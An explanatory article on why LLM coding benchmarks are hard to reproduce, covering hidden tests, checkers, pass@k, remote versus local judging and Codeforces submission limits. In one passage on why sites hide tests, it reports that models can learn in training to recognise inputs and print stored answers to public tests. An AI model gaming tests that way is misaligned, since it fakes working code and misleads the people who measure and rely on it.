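# Hidden tests and third-party judges: why LLM coding benchmarks are hard to rerun, and how local evaluation changes that

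## How a coding benchmark decides that a program is correct

A coding benchmark for large language models (LLMs) is a set of programming problems with a procedure for scoring the programs a model writes. Many of the harder benchmarks take their problems from competitive programming, in which contestants read a short, exact problem statement and write a program that must give the right output for every permitted input, within time and memory limits. A website called an online judge grades each submission automatically by compiling the program, running it on stored tests and returning a verdict.

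Several large contest sites do not let outsiders download their stored tests, so a researcher who copies a problem gets the statement but no way to score an answer. How a benchmark's makers dealt with the missing tests largely determines whether anyone else can rerun the benchmark, add a newer model to its table or trust the numbers in it.

### From model output to verdict

The model receives the problem statement as text and usually replies with some reasoning followed by a program. A script then extracts the program. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with problems from three contest sites, prompts the model to put its code between fixed delimiters so that the script can find it. If the reply doesn't follow this format, the model can lose a point for a program that would have worked.

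In an ordinary programming contest, the judging system compiles a submission once and then, for each test, prepares the input, runs the program and checks the output. *Submission judging verdicts*, Far Eastern Federal University's manual for one such system, lists these steps. Every run has time and memory limits. One problem file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, allows ten seconds and 256 megabytes for each of 100 test inputs.

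Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, write the routine down as two functions. Let *r* be the program, and let test number *k* consist of an input *i*ₖ and an expected output *o*ₖ. An execution function *f* runs the program, and a judgment function *g* compares what came out with what should have:

output on test *k* = *f*(*r*, *i*ₖ)

verdict on test *k* = *g*(output on test *k*, *o*ₖ)

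The verdict is one of six: accepted, wrong answer, time limit exceeded, memory limit exceeded, compile error or runtime error. Most LLM benchmarks count a program as correct only if the verdict is "accepted" on every test, so a program that fails one test in a hundred scores the same as one that fails them all. The USA Computing Olympiad, by contrast, gives points to partly working programs, and its *Final Results* (2024) shows a separate verdict for each test.

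### What the samples leave out

A problem statement normally includes a few example inputs and outputs, called sample tests. The organisers use a larger set, the official tests, to decide whether to accept a program. Official tests are called hidden tests if people outside the organising body cannot download them.

An invented problem shows why the difference matters. The input is a list of up to 200,000 integers, and the program must print the largest sum of one or more consecutive entries. The only sample is the list 2, −3, 4, −1, 2, with the answer 5 (from 4 − 1 + 2).

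Two contestants write programs that a judge would accept if it ran only the sample. The first program keeps a running total, resets it to zero whenever it turns negative, and remembers the best total so far, starting from zero. It prints 5 on the sample, but on the hidden test −4, −2, −7 it prints 0. The right answer is −2, because the statement requires at least one entry. The second program tries every possible stretch of the list. It never gives a wrong answer, but a list of 200,000 entries has about 20 billion stretches, and the judge stops the run long before it ends.

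Adding random tests would not reliably help. If a tester draws lists of twenty numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative, a list with no positive numbers turns up only about once in a million draws, so somebody has to think of that case and add it deliberately.

A false positive is a wrong program that the tests accept, and a false negative is a correct program that they reject. Official judges' verdicts are the best available standard of correctness, but they can be wrong in both ways. LeetCode's *New Contest Rule (Updated in Sep 2024)* (2024) sets out which submissions the site will judge again after a contest if either error occurs, and invites users to submit more test cases.

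### Checkers, interactors and validators

Comparing outputs often means only checking that two pieces of text match, but even this check can go wrong. AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, once had to fix an official judge that rejected outputs with extra line breaks, although the local testing tool AtCoder had given contestants accepted them.

Matching text fails when a problem has several right answers. If a problem asks for any two positions whose entries add up to ten, for example, the judge needs a checker (also called a special judge), a program that decides whether an output is valid. *CodeElo* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 30% of contest problems have no unique correct output. A benchmark that scores such problems by matching text will reject correct programs. Jain and colleagues avoid these errors by filtering the problems out with keyword rules, but this means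 that a model never faces a whole contest as a human contestant does.

In some problems, the program gets its input by sending queries as it runs. It might have to find a secret number, for example, by sending queries such as "is it larger than 50?" and reading the replies. The replies come from an interactor, a judge program that runs alongside the contestant's. A file of expected outputs can't replace the interactor, because each reply depends on the query. *InteractBench* (2026), a benchmark of such problems, distinguishes interactors that fix the secret before the run from adaptive ones, which may change it as long as it stays consistent with every reply so far. Adaptive interactors are meant to make it harder for a program to pass with a lucky guess, which can happen when the secret is fixed.

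*CodeHacker* (2026), which describes a method for generating tests that break faulty programs, defines a validator as a program that checks a test input against the problem's constraints and format. If the problem statement promises at most 200,000 entries and a test contains 300,000, a correct program may crash. Even AtCoder, which runs programming contests, has used flawed input in one of its own, and it apologised in *Input Data Failure in ABC283*. It counted the results towards ratings only because the flaw had affected few contestants.

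### Counting accepted programs

An LLM can write a different program each time it meets the same problem, so benchmark makers usually draw several. The common measure is pass@k, which Josifoski, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *Flows*, define as the probability that a set of *k* sampled programs contains at least one correct one. If a model writes *n* programs for a problem and the judge accepts *c* of them, the usual estimate is

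pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to pick *b* things out of *a*. The fraction is the chance that all *k* picks are rejects. For example:

- A model writes 10 programs for one problem, and the judge accepts 3.
- pass@1 = 3/10 = 0.30
- pass@5 = 1 − C(7, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.92

The benchmark's score is the average over all problems. Jain and colleagues, for instance, draw ten programs per problem and report pass@1.

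Weak tests inflate pass@*k* more as *k* grows. If all ten programs for a problem are wrong but the tests accept one of them, pass@1 for that problem rises from 0 to 0.10, while pass@10 rises from 0 to 1.

### Why sites hide their tests, and which do

Coding contests keep their tests hidden during the contest because a contestant who had them could write a program that recognises each input and prints the stored answer. Models can learn to do the same in training. Together AI, a cloud company, rewarded a coding model only for passing every test, partly out of concern that giving credit for passing only some would teach it to print the answers to the public tests.

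That reason weakens once the contest is over, and some platforms then release their tests. HackerEarth opens them when a challenge ends, according to *How do I see the internal or hidden test cases?* But many sites keep old problems up for practice, and hard-coded answers would still pass if the tests were public. Good tests also take a lot of work to write. Quan and colleagues describe official tests as often adversarial and say that strong competitors put much labour into them. In some Codeforces rounds, contestants also try to break one another's programs with their own inputs, which the site calls hacking.

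The commercial value of such a collection can change a site's policy, as it did at AtCoder. The company used to put its tests on Dropbox for users to review and study. It stopped for the time being after finding that people were copying its judge system to other environments (*Suspension of Test Case Publication*). The notice appears in AtCoder's *Post Archive* between announcements of contests on 14 and 21 December 2024. The company now advertises AtCoder Datasets, a licensing scheme for AI developers that includes full test sets and checkers, which it describes as "non-public judge data".

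The six sources that matter most for LLM benchmarks differ a good deal in what they release:

- Codeforces, a contest site with a large rated field, displays its tests but cuts the long ones short. Jain and colleagues ran into this, and the user captainkhan (2026), in *A kind request to Codeforces*, was still complaining about it in April 2026.
- AtCoder published complete tests until December 2024, and Jain and colleagues used them directly. A new benchmark cannot count on that for later contests.
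- LeetCode, a site for practising job-interview problems, does not expose its hidden tests, as Josifoski and colleagues found.
- The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, has no single practice, because separate organisers run its regional contests and its World Finals.
- The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for school students, releases its tests. *InteractBench* reuses its official test suites and checkers, and a collection on Hugging Face holds the problems of 2020 to 2024 with tests and the organisers' solutions.
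- The USA Computing Olympiad (USACO) also lets people download test data, though not always in good order: dx24816 (2018), in *USACO 2011-2012 Analysis Mode*, reported older files full of garbled characters.

### Three things that "reproduce" can mean

Rescoring means rejudging the programs that a model wrote for the original study. It requires the saved programs, the tests, the checkers and the same limits, but no access to the model. Because the programs are the same, any change in a verdict comes from the judging.

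Rerunning means asking the same model to write new programs. The researcher also needs the original prompt and sampling settings, and access to the model, which a company may have withdrawn. Scores will shift a little even with an identical judge, because the sampling is random.

Extending means running a different model under the old conditions, usually to add a row to a table of results. A change of judge does the most harm here, because the gap between the new row and the old ones could then come from the judges as well as the models. Together AI reused an existing benchmark's evaluation code unchanged to keep its results consistent with the published leaderboard. The number of problems also matters. Josifoski and colleagues report a solve rate of 26.9% for GPT-4 on 68 recent Codeforces problems, plus or minus 11 percentage points, so a lead of a few points on a set of that size is weak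 evidence that a new model is better.

### Two ways around hidden tests

In remote judging, a benchmark maker who lacks the official tests submits programs to the site that has them. Josifoski and colleagues built software that submits each program to the site's own judge and reads the verdict off the page, and Quan and colleagues use a bot to do the same on Codeforces. This lets the benchmark use the site's official tests, checkers and machines. Quan and colleagues claim "zero false positives", which is true if "correct" means accepted by the site. However, researchers must rescore, rerun and extend the benchmark through a website they do not control.

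The alternative is to write substitute tests. Jain and colleagues had an LLM write small programs that generate two kinds of random input and four kinds designed to be awkward, then ran those inputs on solutions known to be correct. They kept fewer than 25 inputs per problem because they found that pass@1 stabilizes at about twenty. Anyone can run such tests on their own machine, as often as they like. But a stable score shows only that more inputs from the same generators would catch few additional errors. If none of the generators produces a list of negative numbers, the contestant's program that starts from zero will still pass.

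## What a published score depends on

A published score depends on several choices, including whether to use a site's own judge or substitute tests, and a reader can't tell from the score which were made. In 2025, for example, OpenAI reported a Codeforces rating of 2719 for o4-mini, but *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured 2116 for o4-mini-high, the same model at its highest reasoning setting.

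OpenAI let the model use a terminal to compile and test its programs, and allowed several attempts at each problem. Zheng and colleagues gave it no tools and counted one attempt. When they varied the number of attempts for o4-mini at its medium setting, its rating rose from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten. They conjecture that the terminal and other tools explain most of the remaining gap with OpenAI's rating, which is almost 400 points.

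### What an outsider needs

A researcher who wants to obtain a published score again needs seven things:

- Problems: the exact list, with the statements and prompt that the model received.
- Tests: the official ones, or the same substitutes.
- Checkers, and interactors for problems that need them. These don't always come with the tests. The USACO website offers test data and official solutions but no checkers or validators, so for *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a study of automated judging, experienced competitive programmers had to write a validator for every problem.
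- A judge with the same compiler settings, the same time and memory limits, and a machine of similar speed.
- Model outputs: the programs that the original researchers scored. Without them, nobody can rescore the study.
- The attempt limit, and the rule for choosing which programs to submit if the model wrote more than the limit allows.
- Scoring code, which turns verdicts into a pass rate or a rating.

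Scoring code matters most when the score is a rating. Human contestants earn more points for solving a problem sooner, but a model that can work on every problem at once has no comparable solving time. Quan and colleagues assume that the model submits every program within the first minute. OpenAI (2025), in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, gives the model the median score of the humans who solved the same problem after the same number of failed attempts. Zheng and colleagues leave time out of the calculation and estimate that assuming instant submission adds 200 to 300 rating points. Ratings from these three sources are therefore on different scales, although all are measured against Codeforces contestants.

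### CodeElo: verdicts from Codeforces

Quan and colleagues at Alibaba published CodeElo in January 2025 with ratings for 33 models, 30 of them open-source. The problems come from Codeforces contests held between 4 May and 4 November 2024. The team dropped Division 1 contests, the hardest category, because most models struggled with even the easiest problems there. That left 54 contests and, by the team's count, 387 problems.

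For each model, the team's bot submits up to eight programs per problem to Codeforces. The model loses points for failed attempts before an accepted one, as a human would. The scoring code ranks the model's total against the human results for that contest and calculates the rating that corresponds to that rank. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rating, 1578, above nearly 90% of human participants. The best open-source model, QwQ-32B-Preview, reached 1261.

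The team had three reasons for remote judging:

- Substitutes for the hidden tests can be weak. Quan and colleagues cite figures for CodeContests, an older dataset: programs that pass all its tests may still give a wrong answer (about 4%) or run too slowly (about 42%).
- The 30% or so of problems without a unique correct output need checkers, which are often unavailable and sometimes hard to write.
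- Run times depend on the machine. If the limit is two seconds, a program that takes 1.9 seconds on Codeforces may fail on a slower computer and pass easily on a faster one.

Submitting to Codeforces deals with all three, but it leaves the benchmark without its own judge. Quan and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that they could evaluate programs independently if they had the hidden tests and checkers, but "we cannot provide them either."

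Access to the bot is also restricted. Quan and colleagues have released the rating calculation in the project's code repository, but not the submission system. Anyone who wants to use that system must fill in an agreement, email it to an Alibaba address and wait for a token and a server address. They could instead write a new submission program that fits the repository's interface, so that they no longer need Alibaba, but they would still depend on Codeforces.

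The score also depends on the prompt. CodeElo's standard prompt asks for C++. When Quan and colleagues let models choose the language, nearly all wrote Python more than 95% of the time, but every model they compared in both languages had a higher rating in C++. A researcher who tests a new model without asking for C++ will probably underrate it.

There is also some doubt about which problems the published scores cover. The text counts 387 problems, but the percentages in the table fit a total of 398. The weakest model's pass@1 is 0.75%, which matches three problems out of 398, while three out of 387 would be 0.78%. The other pass@1 figures also fit 398, and the separate pass rates for easy, medium and hard problems fit totals of 78, 50 and 270, which add up to 398. *InteractBench* gives a third figure, 408, which matches the 387 after adding back the three Division 1 contests, with seven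 problems each on average. These differences are too small to change the ranking of strong and weak models, but anyone who tries to match a score exactly will have to find out which 11 problems account for the gap between the text and the table.

### LiveCodeBench Pro: from emailed results to a local judge

Zheng and colleagues released LiveCodeBench Pro in June 2025 and published it later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. By 25 April 2025, it had 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC and IOI series, and some university contests. The team collected each problem during its contest, before solutions appeared online, to reduce the chance that a model had already seen the answer.

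The first version relied on Codeforces and QOJ, another online judge, for verdicts. The team required contests to expose their full test sets when they ended, but Codeforces displays long tests only in part, so its full test sets help only someone who submits a program. Zheng and colleagues list the lack of their own test generator as a limitation and expect building one to give them more control over evaluation.

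Outsiders could generate answers but not judge them. The early instructions in GavinZhengOI's repository *LiveCodeBench Pro* provide a script that downloads the problems, sends each one to a model and saves the replies in a file. The user then emails the file to the project for evaluation. Evaluating a new model therefore required the makers' time as well as access to two websites.

Later versions of *LiveCodeBench Pro* include a local judge called LightCPVerifier. Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made model evaluations hosted by the UK government, runs this judge in a Docker container (an isolated software environment) in its version of the benchmark. Its list of differences from the original project doesn't mention the judge, so the original presumably uses it too. The change to a local judge came after the June 2025 paper and before August 2026, when *InteractBench* classed the benchmark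 as self-contained. The Inspect Evals version dates from autumn 2025 at the earliest, because its problem set runs to September of that year.

This history probably explains why two published comparisons disagree about LiveCodeBench Pro. LiveOIBench, a 2025 benchmark of olympiad problems, lists it as not offline, which fits the version in the LiveCodeBench Pro paper. InteractBench marks it as self-contained, which fits the version with the local judge.

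The local judge takes its tests from a separate dataset on Hugging Face. Inspect Evals calls them hidden test cases but does not give their origin. They can't all be copies from the public pages of Codeforces, so whoever compiled the dataset must have found some elsewhere or written substitutes. Substitutes can be good. *AutoCode* (2025) describes a system that generates tests with language models and reports 98.7% consistency with official judgments. A researcher would need a similar figure for LiveCodeBench Pro's dataset to know how often the local judge and Codeforces disagree.

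Three details of the packaged version can also affect a score:

- Inspect Evals skips missing test cases, and the dataset has none for problems from July to September 2025. Two researchers can compare scores only if they used the same release of the tests.
- A program counts as correct if the verdict is "accepted" and as incorrect for any other result. The other results include internal judge errors, so a fault in the judge lowers the model's score unless somebody finds it in the logs.
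- The judge's container needs elevated privileges on the host machine, which the administrators of a shared cluster may refuse.

In Inspect Evals' own results, GPT-4.1 mini solved 28.1% of 89 easy problems from the first quarter of 2025, close to the 28.2% that Zheng and colleagues reported for the same model on easy problems. This match is only weak evidence of a successful rerun, because the new result has a standard error of 4.8 percentage points. Scores of 24% or 32% would also have been compatible with the published figure.

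The two runs almost certainly covered different problems as well. Every percentage that Zheng and colleagues give for easy and medium problems matches a whole number of problems out of 71. For example, 28.2% is 20 out of 71, and the best medium score, 53.5%, is 38 out of 71. So the main results table seems to cover 71 problems at each of those two levels, not the full collection of 584. The full collection must contain far more than 71 easy problems, because its average difficulty is 1827 and the team classes everything up to 2000 as easy. In a set of 71, each problem is worth 1.4 percentage points, so a researcher needs to know which problems were used.

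### Company evaluations: OpenAI and StepFun

AI companies also run their own evaluations on Codeforces problems and differ widely in what they release. In February 2025 OpenAI reported a rating of 2724 for an early version of its model o3, which would have placed it among the top 200 active contestants. The test set was 12 contests from December 2023 to August 2024, all later than the model's training data. OpenAI left out one contest because it had an interactive problem that was inconvenient to grade.

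OpenAI ran the complete set of tests for each problem on its own machines. It then compared its judge with the official one, in part by manually submitting solutions for the hardest problems to Codeforces. This makes the verdicts credible, but OpenAI did not release the tests or explain how it got them.

The tests are not the only obstacle to repeating the result. For each problem o3 wrote 1,162 programs, a learned scoring function ranked them, and OpenAI submitted up to ten. The effect was large on some problems. On one with a difficulty rating of 2300, only six of the 1,162 programs were correct. Ten programs picked at random would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, as the pass@*k* formula shows:

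pass@10 = 1 − C(1156, 10)/C(1162, 10) ≈ 0.05

With the ranking, the first program submitted was accepted, and the problem counted as solved. An outsider with the tests, the checkers and o3 would still get a lower score without the scoring function.

OpenAI's earlier system o1-ioi, a version of its model o1 trained further for olympiad problems, gives a clearer measure of how much selection adds. OpenAI reports three ratings for it:

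- 1807 without any special selection
- 2092 after discarding programs that failed the public tests
- 2214 with the full selection strategy

The model is the same in all three cases. If a table listed only "o1-ioi, 2214", readers would attribute to the model about 400 points that came from the procedure around it.

StepFun, a Chinese AI company, took a more open approach for its model Step 3.5 Flash. The model's technical report, *Step 3.5 Flash* (February 2026), describes a benchmark of 53 problems from Division 2, an easier category of Codeforces contest. StepFun wrote substitute tests, starting with many small inputs and adding large random ones. It then designed awkward cases after studying common errors and programs that other contestants had broken. For some problems, a program generated inputs until it found one that separated a failed submission from the correct ones.

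To check the tests, StepFun ran programs whose official verdicts it knew. According to *Step 3.5 Flash*, the local judge accepted all the correct programs and rejected 92.45% of the failed ones. That percentage equals 49 out of 53, which suggests that StepFun tried one failed program per problem and that the judge wrongly accepted four. StepFun's ratings allow eight attempts per problem, which increases the effect of such false positives on the ratings.

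StepFun has published the problems, limits, tests and checker names under a licence that allows reuse, along with the prompt and the compile commands. Other researchers can therefore look for the errors and add tests that catch them. The example script runs each program without a time or memory limit, so researchers need to add their own. Otherwise, a program that tries every stretch of a 200,000-entry list would pass if the researcher waited long enough.

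StepFun's results also depend on the programming language, even though the company doubles the time limit for Python and Java. StepFun's model, Step 3.5 Flash, has the highest average accuracy on the company's benchmark in C++ (86.1%) and Python (81.5%), but in Java it comes third (77.1%), behind Gemini 3.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2.

The ratings deserve more caution than the accuracies. *Step 3.5 Flash* gives the model a rating of 2489, but warns that such ratings may not be directly comparable with human ones. The calculation assumes that the model submits everything at the start of the contest, and the best models now do so well in Division 2 that their ratings can become statistical outliers. StepFun offers the ratings for comparing models with one another, and the published data supports that use better than a comparison with people.

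OpenAI's verdicts are probably closer to those of Codeforces, because OpenAI ran the complete tests. StepFun's verdicts are less accurate, but readers can inspect their main source of error.

### Live contests

A company can also enter a model in a live contest. The problems are new, so the model can't have seen them in training, and the contest fixes the limits in advance. If the organisers also score the programs, the company doesn't control the tests or the judge.

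OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the 2024 IOI. The company submitted programs through a portal hosted by a member of the olympiad's technical committee. The system competed under the same conditions as the contestants, with ten hours for six problems and up to 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile.

The same paper contains two higher scores for those six problems, and neither is a live result. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, o1-ioi reached 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold. A later version of o3 scored 395.64 under the normal submission limit, but OpenAI ran it after the event. A reader who sees "gold at IOI 2024" needs to know which of the three scores the phrase refers to.

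Two years later, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reported 535.4 out of 600 for a system run during IOI 2026. The gold threshold was 361.12, and the best human scored 498.27. The system worked under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. But a score also depends on who judges the programs, and matching the contestants' limits does not mean that the organisers did the scoring.

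Ginsburg also shows how much of such a score can come from the procedure around a model. On the IOI 2025 problems, a smaller model scored 130 points before specialised training and 291 after it. The same trained model reached 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3, when used with a method that repeatedly generates, tests and corrects programs.

OpenAI's perfect score at the AtCoder finals in July 2026 carries authority because the organiser judged it. But like any live result, it comes from a single event with a small set of problems. At the IOI, each problem is worth 100 of the 600 points, so one lucky or unlucky problem can change the total by a sixth of the maximum. Nobody can repeat a live contest to measure how much the score varies, because solutions soon circulate and the problems are no longer new.

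Outsiders may still be able to rescore a live result if the organisers release their tests. The IOI releases its tests, and OpenAI published programs that o1-ioi wrote for the 2024 problems, so anyone can judge those programs again. To check the AtCoder result independently, a researcher would need the programs and either access to AtCoder's judge or a licence for its data.

The table below compares what an outsider can obtain for five of these evaluations. The LiveCodeBench Pro column describes the later version with the local judge.

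| What an outsider needs | CodeElo | LiveCodeBench Pro | OpenAI, o3 on Codeforces | StepFun | OpenAI, live at IOI 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | Public, but the count is unclear (387 or 398) | Public dataset | Listed by contest | Public dataset | Public |
| Tests | Hidden, usable only through Codeforces | Public dataset of unstated origin, with gaps | Complete set, not released | Public substitutes | Official and public |
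| Checkers | On Codeforces | Not described | Not released | Named for each problem | Official and public |
| Judge | Codeforces | LightCPVerifier, run locally | In-house, compared with Codeforces | Example script, limits left to the user | Portal hosted by a committee member |
| Model outputs | No release mentioned | Linked examples in the original paper | Counts of accepted programs | Not in the dataset | Some programs printed |
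| Attempts per problem | 8 | 1 | 10, chosen from 1,162 | 8 | 50, chosen from a larger pool |
| Scoring | Code public | Accuracy calculated locally | Method described | CodeElo's method, without time penalties | Official IOI points |

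## Submitting to someone else's judge: rules, limits and what they rule out

Remote judging gives a researcher official verdicts with almost no preparation, because the site supplies the tests, checkers and machines. *AetherCode* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of olympiad and university contest problems, acknowledges that remote judging lets benchmark makers indirectly use high-quality tests written by professional problem setters.

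They still argue against it because submitting by bot may break the site's rules, and because limits on how often a user can submit hinder experiments.

### What the rules cover

Codeforces has a public API, an interface through which one program requests data or services from another, but it cannot judge programs. As of May 2026, all 18 methods that Codeforces lists only return data, such as problems, standings, rating changes and the verdicts on past submissions. Papers still sometimes describe remote judging as evaluation through an API. For example, *LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 403 olympiad problems, criticises earlier work for its "reliance on online platform APIs". Such descriptions usually mean that a bot submitted programs through the website, as CodeElo's does.

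Codeforces allows one API request every two seconds, or 43,200 a day. This limit affects scripts that collect standings for a rating calculation, but not how many programs a researcher can submit. The API is also little help for checking a local judge against human programs with known verdicts, because it returns source code only for a user's own submissions or to the managers of a contest.

It is less clear whether Codeforces permits automated submission. Wang and colleagues write that it "explicitly prohibits the use of crawlers on its judging interface", but they don't quote the rule. A commenter on a 2025 post by WuHongxun quotes two clauses from the site's terms, which forbid any use that may damage the website or that affects other people's access to it. Neither clause mentions bots. A bot that submits a few programs an hour might be acceptable under that wording, but one that fills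 the queue would not be. A researcher would need to read the current terms in full and ask Codeforces.

Quan and colleagues say they kept strictly to the terms, and they restrict CodeElo to academic use outside live contests. They left the submission software out of their release until they had assessed the risks and sought permission from Codeforces. In the meantime, they recommended that other researchers reproduce the method independently, which leaves each team to settle the question of permission for itself.

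Codeforces also has a rule about AI, but it deals with cheating. In September 2024 the site's founder, MikeMirzayanov, barred contestants from giving a problem to an AI system to get a solution. The rule covers everyone in a rated round, including unofficial participants, and can extend to unrated rounds. Outside such contests, people may use AI freely for practice and "non-competitive problem-solving".

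So a model may write a program for an old problem, but the rule doesn't cover whether a bot may submit thousands of programs. It stops a researcher from entering a model in an ordinary live round, when the problems are newest. The researcher has to wait until the round ends, and by then people may have started to publish solutions.

Users have reported tighter limits in practice. Around December 2024, some said that Codeforces had capped submissions at 250 a day, apparently for each account. In March 2025, users noticed that VJudge, a site for practising problems from many online judges, no longer let them submit to Codeforces through its bot accounts. That September, _Mahmoud_Ayman (2025) reported in *Problem with VJudge Submitting to Codeforces* that submissions from VJudge to Codeforces were failing altogether, while other judges seemed to work.

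The figure of 250 is uncertain. It doesn't appear in the API documentation or in Mirzayanov's 2025 post about bots. In a thread started by Conqueror_of_Dominater69 around October 2025, several people proposed a daily cap as though the site had none. The calculations below assume 250.

### Counting the submissions

The largest number of submissions that an evaluation can need is

submissions = problems × programs per problem × models × runs

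For CodeElo, this is 387 × 8 × 33 × 1 = 102,168 submissions. One account making 250 a day would need 409 days. Adding one model to the table takes up to 3,096 submissions, or about 12 days.

A bot could make fewer submissions by moving on as soon as the judge accepts a program. But CodeElo's pass rates suggest that the team judged all eight programs for every problem. For example, o1-mini's pass rate on the 50 medium problems is 42.75%, which is 171 out of 400, or eight programs per problem. The total number of submissions was therefore probably close to the maximum.

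The original study may also have been easier to run than a repeat would be now. Its last contest took place in early November 2024 and the paper appeared in January 2025, so the team probably collected many of its verdicts before users began reporting the cap.

The total grows quickly when a researcher wants more than one table of results. The rows below all use CodeElo's 387 problems. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from partway through its training.

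| Evaluation | Submissions | Days at 250 a day |
|---|---|---|
| One model, 1 program per problem | 387 | 1.5 |
| One model, 8 programs per problem | 3,096 | 12 |
| The same, run five times | 15,480 | 62 |
| One model, 100 programs per problem | 38,700 | 155 |
| 20 checkpoints, 8 programs per problem | 61,920 | 248 |
| 33 models, 8 programs per problem | 102,168 | 409 |
| The same, in two programming languages | 204,336 | 817 |
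| 33 models, 8 programs per problem, run five times | 510,840 | 2,043 |

Zou and colleagues avoided this waiting by running an evaluation of about CodeElo's size on their own judge. They tested 34 models on 403 problems, with eight programs per model for each problem, or 109,616 programs in total. At 250 submissions a day, submitting them all would have taken 438 days.

### What researchers leave out

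Measuring pass@*k* takes at least *k* programs per problem, so a limit on submissions also limits *k*. Quan and colleagues chose eight partly to avoid crowding out other users of the site. They acknowledge that this may make their ratings slightly too low, because a human contestant can keep submitting as long as the penalties are smaller than the points for solving the problem. They expected the benefit of further attempts to shrink quickly, and recommended that others also use eight so that results stay comparable.

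Their own results support that expectation for the strongest model but not for some weaker ones. The published percentages fit a total of 398 problems, of which o1-mini solved 158 within four attempts and 159 within eight. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct went from 48 to 66, and Codestral-22B from 27 to 41. Both were still improving substantially when the attempts ran out, so the limit probably lowered their scores more than o1-mini's.

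Studies of how a system picks its best program need far more verdicts. OpenAI found that only six of o3's 1,162 programs for one problem were correct, which required a verdict on every program. At 250 verdicts a day, that would take almost five days. Doing the same for all 387 problems would take nearly five years.

More precise ratings also require many more submissions. Most models' ratings in CodeElo vary between contests with a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points. Averaging over 54 contests reduces the uncertainty to about 50 points. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of contests, halving it to 25 points would take about 216 contests and some 12,400 submissions per model. At 54 usable contests every six months, the set would also have to reach back two years, which makes it more likely that a model saw some of the problems in training. Repeating the whole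 evaluation to measure how much a score changes between runs multiplies the number of submissions again.

Having few samples affects the results of small models most, because they solve so few problems. On the first attempt, Mistral-7B-Instruct solved five of the 398 problems and DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat solved four. A difference of one problem is too small to show which model is better. Yet a university group that fine-tunes a small model (trains an existing model further on its own data) often needs to detect differences of about that size. Comparing ten versions to find out which part of the data helped takes 30,960 submissions, or 124 days. A group with a fixed number of submissions has a strong reason to use them on well-known models and skip such comparisons.

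Submission limits can also restrict comparisons between programming languages. Quan and colleagues compared C++ and Python on only some of the 33 models. They don't give submission limits as the reason, but testing every model again in Python would have doubled the number of submissions.

Judging delays matter as well as submission totals, especially for a system that needs each verdict before it can revise its program. If judging takes 20 minutes, eight successive attempts at one problem take 2 hours and 40 minutes. Delays matter less to a researcher who has already generated all the programs and can leave them in a queue overnight.

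### Load on the site

Waits of that length have happened on Codeforces. On 17 November, RDFZchenyy (2025) complained in *PLEASE BAN THE BOT* that the wait for a verdict had grown from about five minutes the previous Saturday to more than 20. One submission was still unjudged after 45 minutes. Three days later, in *New bot types on CF*, ink65536 (2025) pointed to three accounts with random-looking names. One had sent more than 60 programs in 20 minutes, and the others had sent 50 and 60 in half an hour. The programs were all in Python and ended with the same lines of code, and ink65536 asked whether somebody was using them to train AI.

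Many users thought so. In a thread from about the same time, Hoks_ blamed large companies for filling the queue with AI-generated solutions, and commenters named suspects, but none of them proved who ran the accounts. A later commenter said the problem had become less frequent, but in May 2026 sc3developer (2026), in *This is fine*, again described a queue full of AI-generated programs from hundreds of unrated accounts.

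In spring 2025, the site's founder, MikeMirzayanov, had written that irregular traffic from AI bots seemed to cause more than half of the site's outages. He had just spent several hours banning several thousand bots that had registered for one round. His post is mostly about bots that copy pages and users' programs, so it doesn't show that benchmarks have caused outages. But the defences affect everyone who automates anything on the site. Mirzayanov writes that he constantly changes the detection methods, and the defences have blocked ordinary users by mistake. A harmless research bot may therefore work one month and fail the next.

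Zou and colleagues also object to remote judging because thousands of submissions can overload a platform's servers. How far this objection applies to a benchmark depends on how fast it submits programs. At 250 submissions a day, a bot sends one program about every six minutes, which would hardly lengthen the queue. The busiest account in ink65536's complaint sent three a minute. At that rate, CodeElo's 102,168 submissions would take 24 days without a break, and users would probably notice if several research groups submitted that fast at once.

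Some remedies users have proposed would make things harder for researchers. Hoks_ first suggested requiring people to enter a contest before they could submit freely, but later preferred separate machines for unrated users. Commenters in the same thread later reported that VJudge had begun to require a rated account for submissions to Codeforces. An account that submits only a model's programs cannot earn a rating without breaking the AI rule, so such a requirement would exclude a benchmark that openly runs such an account.

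Another commenter proposed charging AI companies perhaps one dollar for 20 submissions, which would get low priority in the queue. At that price, CodeElo's evaluation would cost about $155 per model, or $5,100 for all 33. Most research groups could afford this, and the arrangement would make clear that they had permission to submit. One user replied that companies probably wouldn't pay, because their current method is cheaper and more efficient.

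### When the judge changes

Even with unlimited submissions, a researcher who returns to an online judge after a year may find that its tests have changed. After a Codeforces round ends, users can keep looking for inputs that break accepted programs, and Codeforces adds the successful ones to the problem's tests. Users call this "uphacking". In about May 2025, the user conqueror_of_timosh asked why identical code had received two different verdicts. Someone explained in a reply that programs accepted during the contest had faced only 15 tests, and that uphacks had added the rest. Codeforces had not rejudged the earlier submissions.

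This affects any rating that compares a model with the contest's human participants. Humans are normally scored on the tests that existed during the round, but the model's program must also pass tests added later, so the model can lose points for a mistake that would not have lowered a human's score. A model tested in 2026 may also face more tests than one tested on the same problem in 2024, so the newer model's score in a table could be slightly too low. The size of this effect depends on how many uphacks each problem has received.

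Old verdicts sometimes change too. In 2021 galen_colin reported that Codeforces had rejudged every submission from a recent round with the later tests included. One of galen_colin's programs went from accepted to time limit exceeded, so the user lost an unofficial first place.

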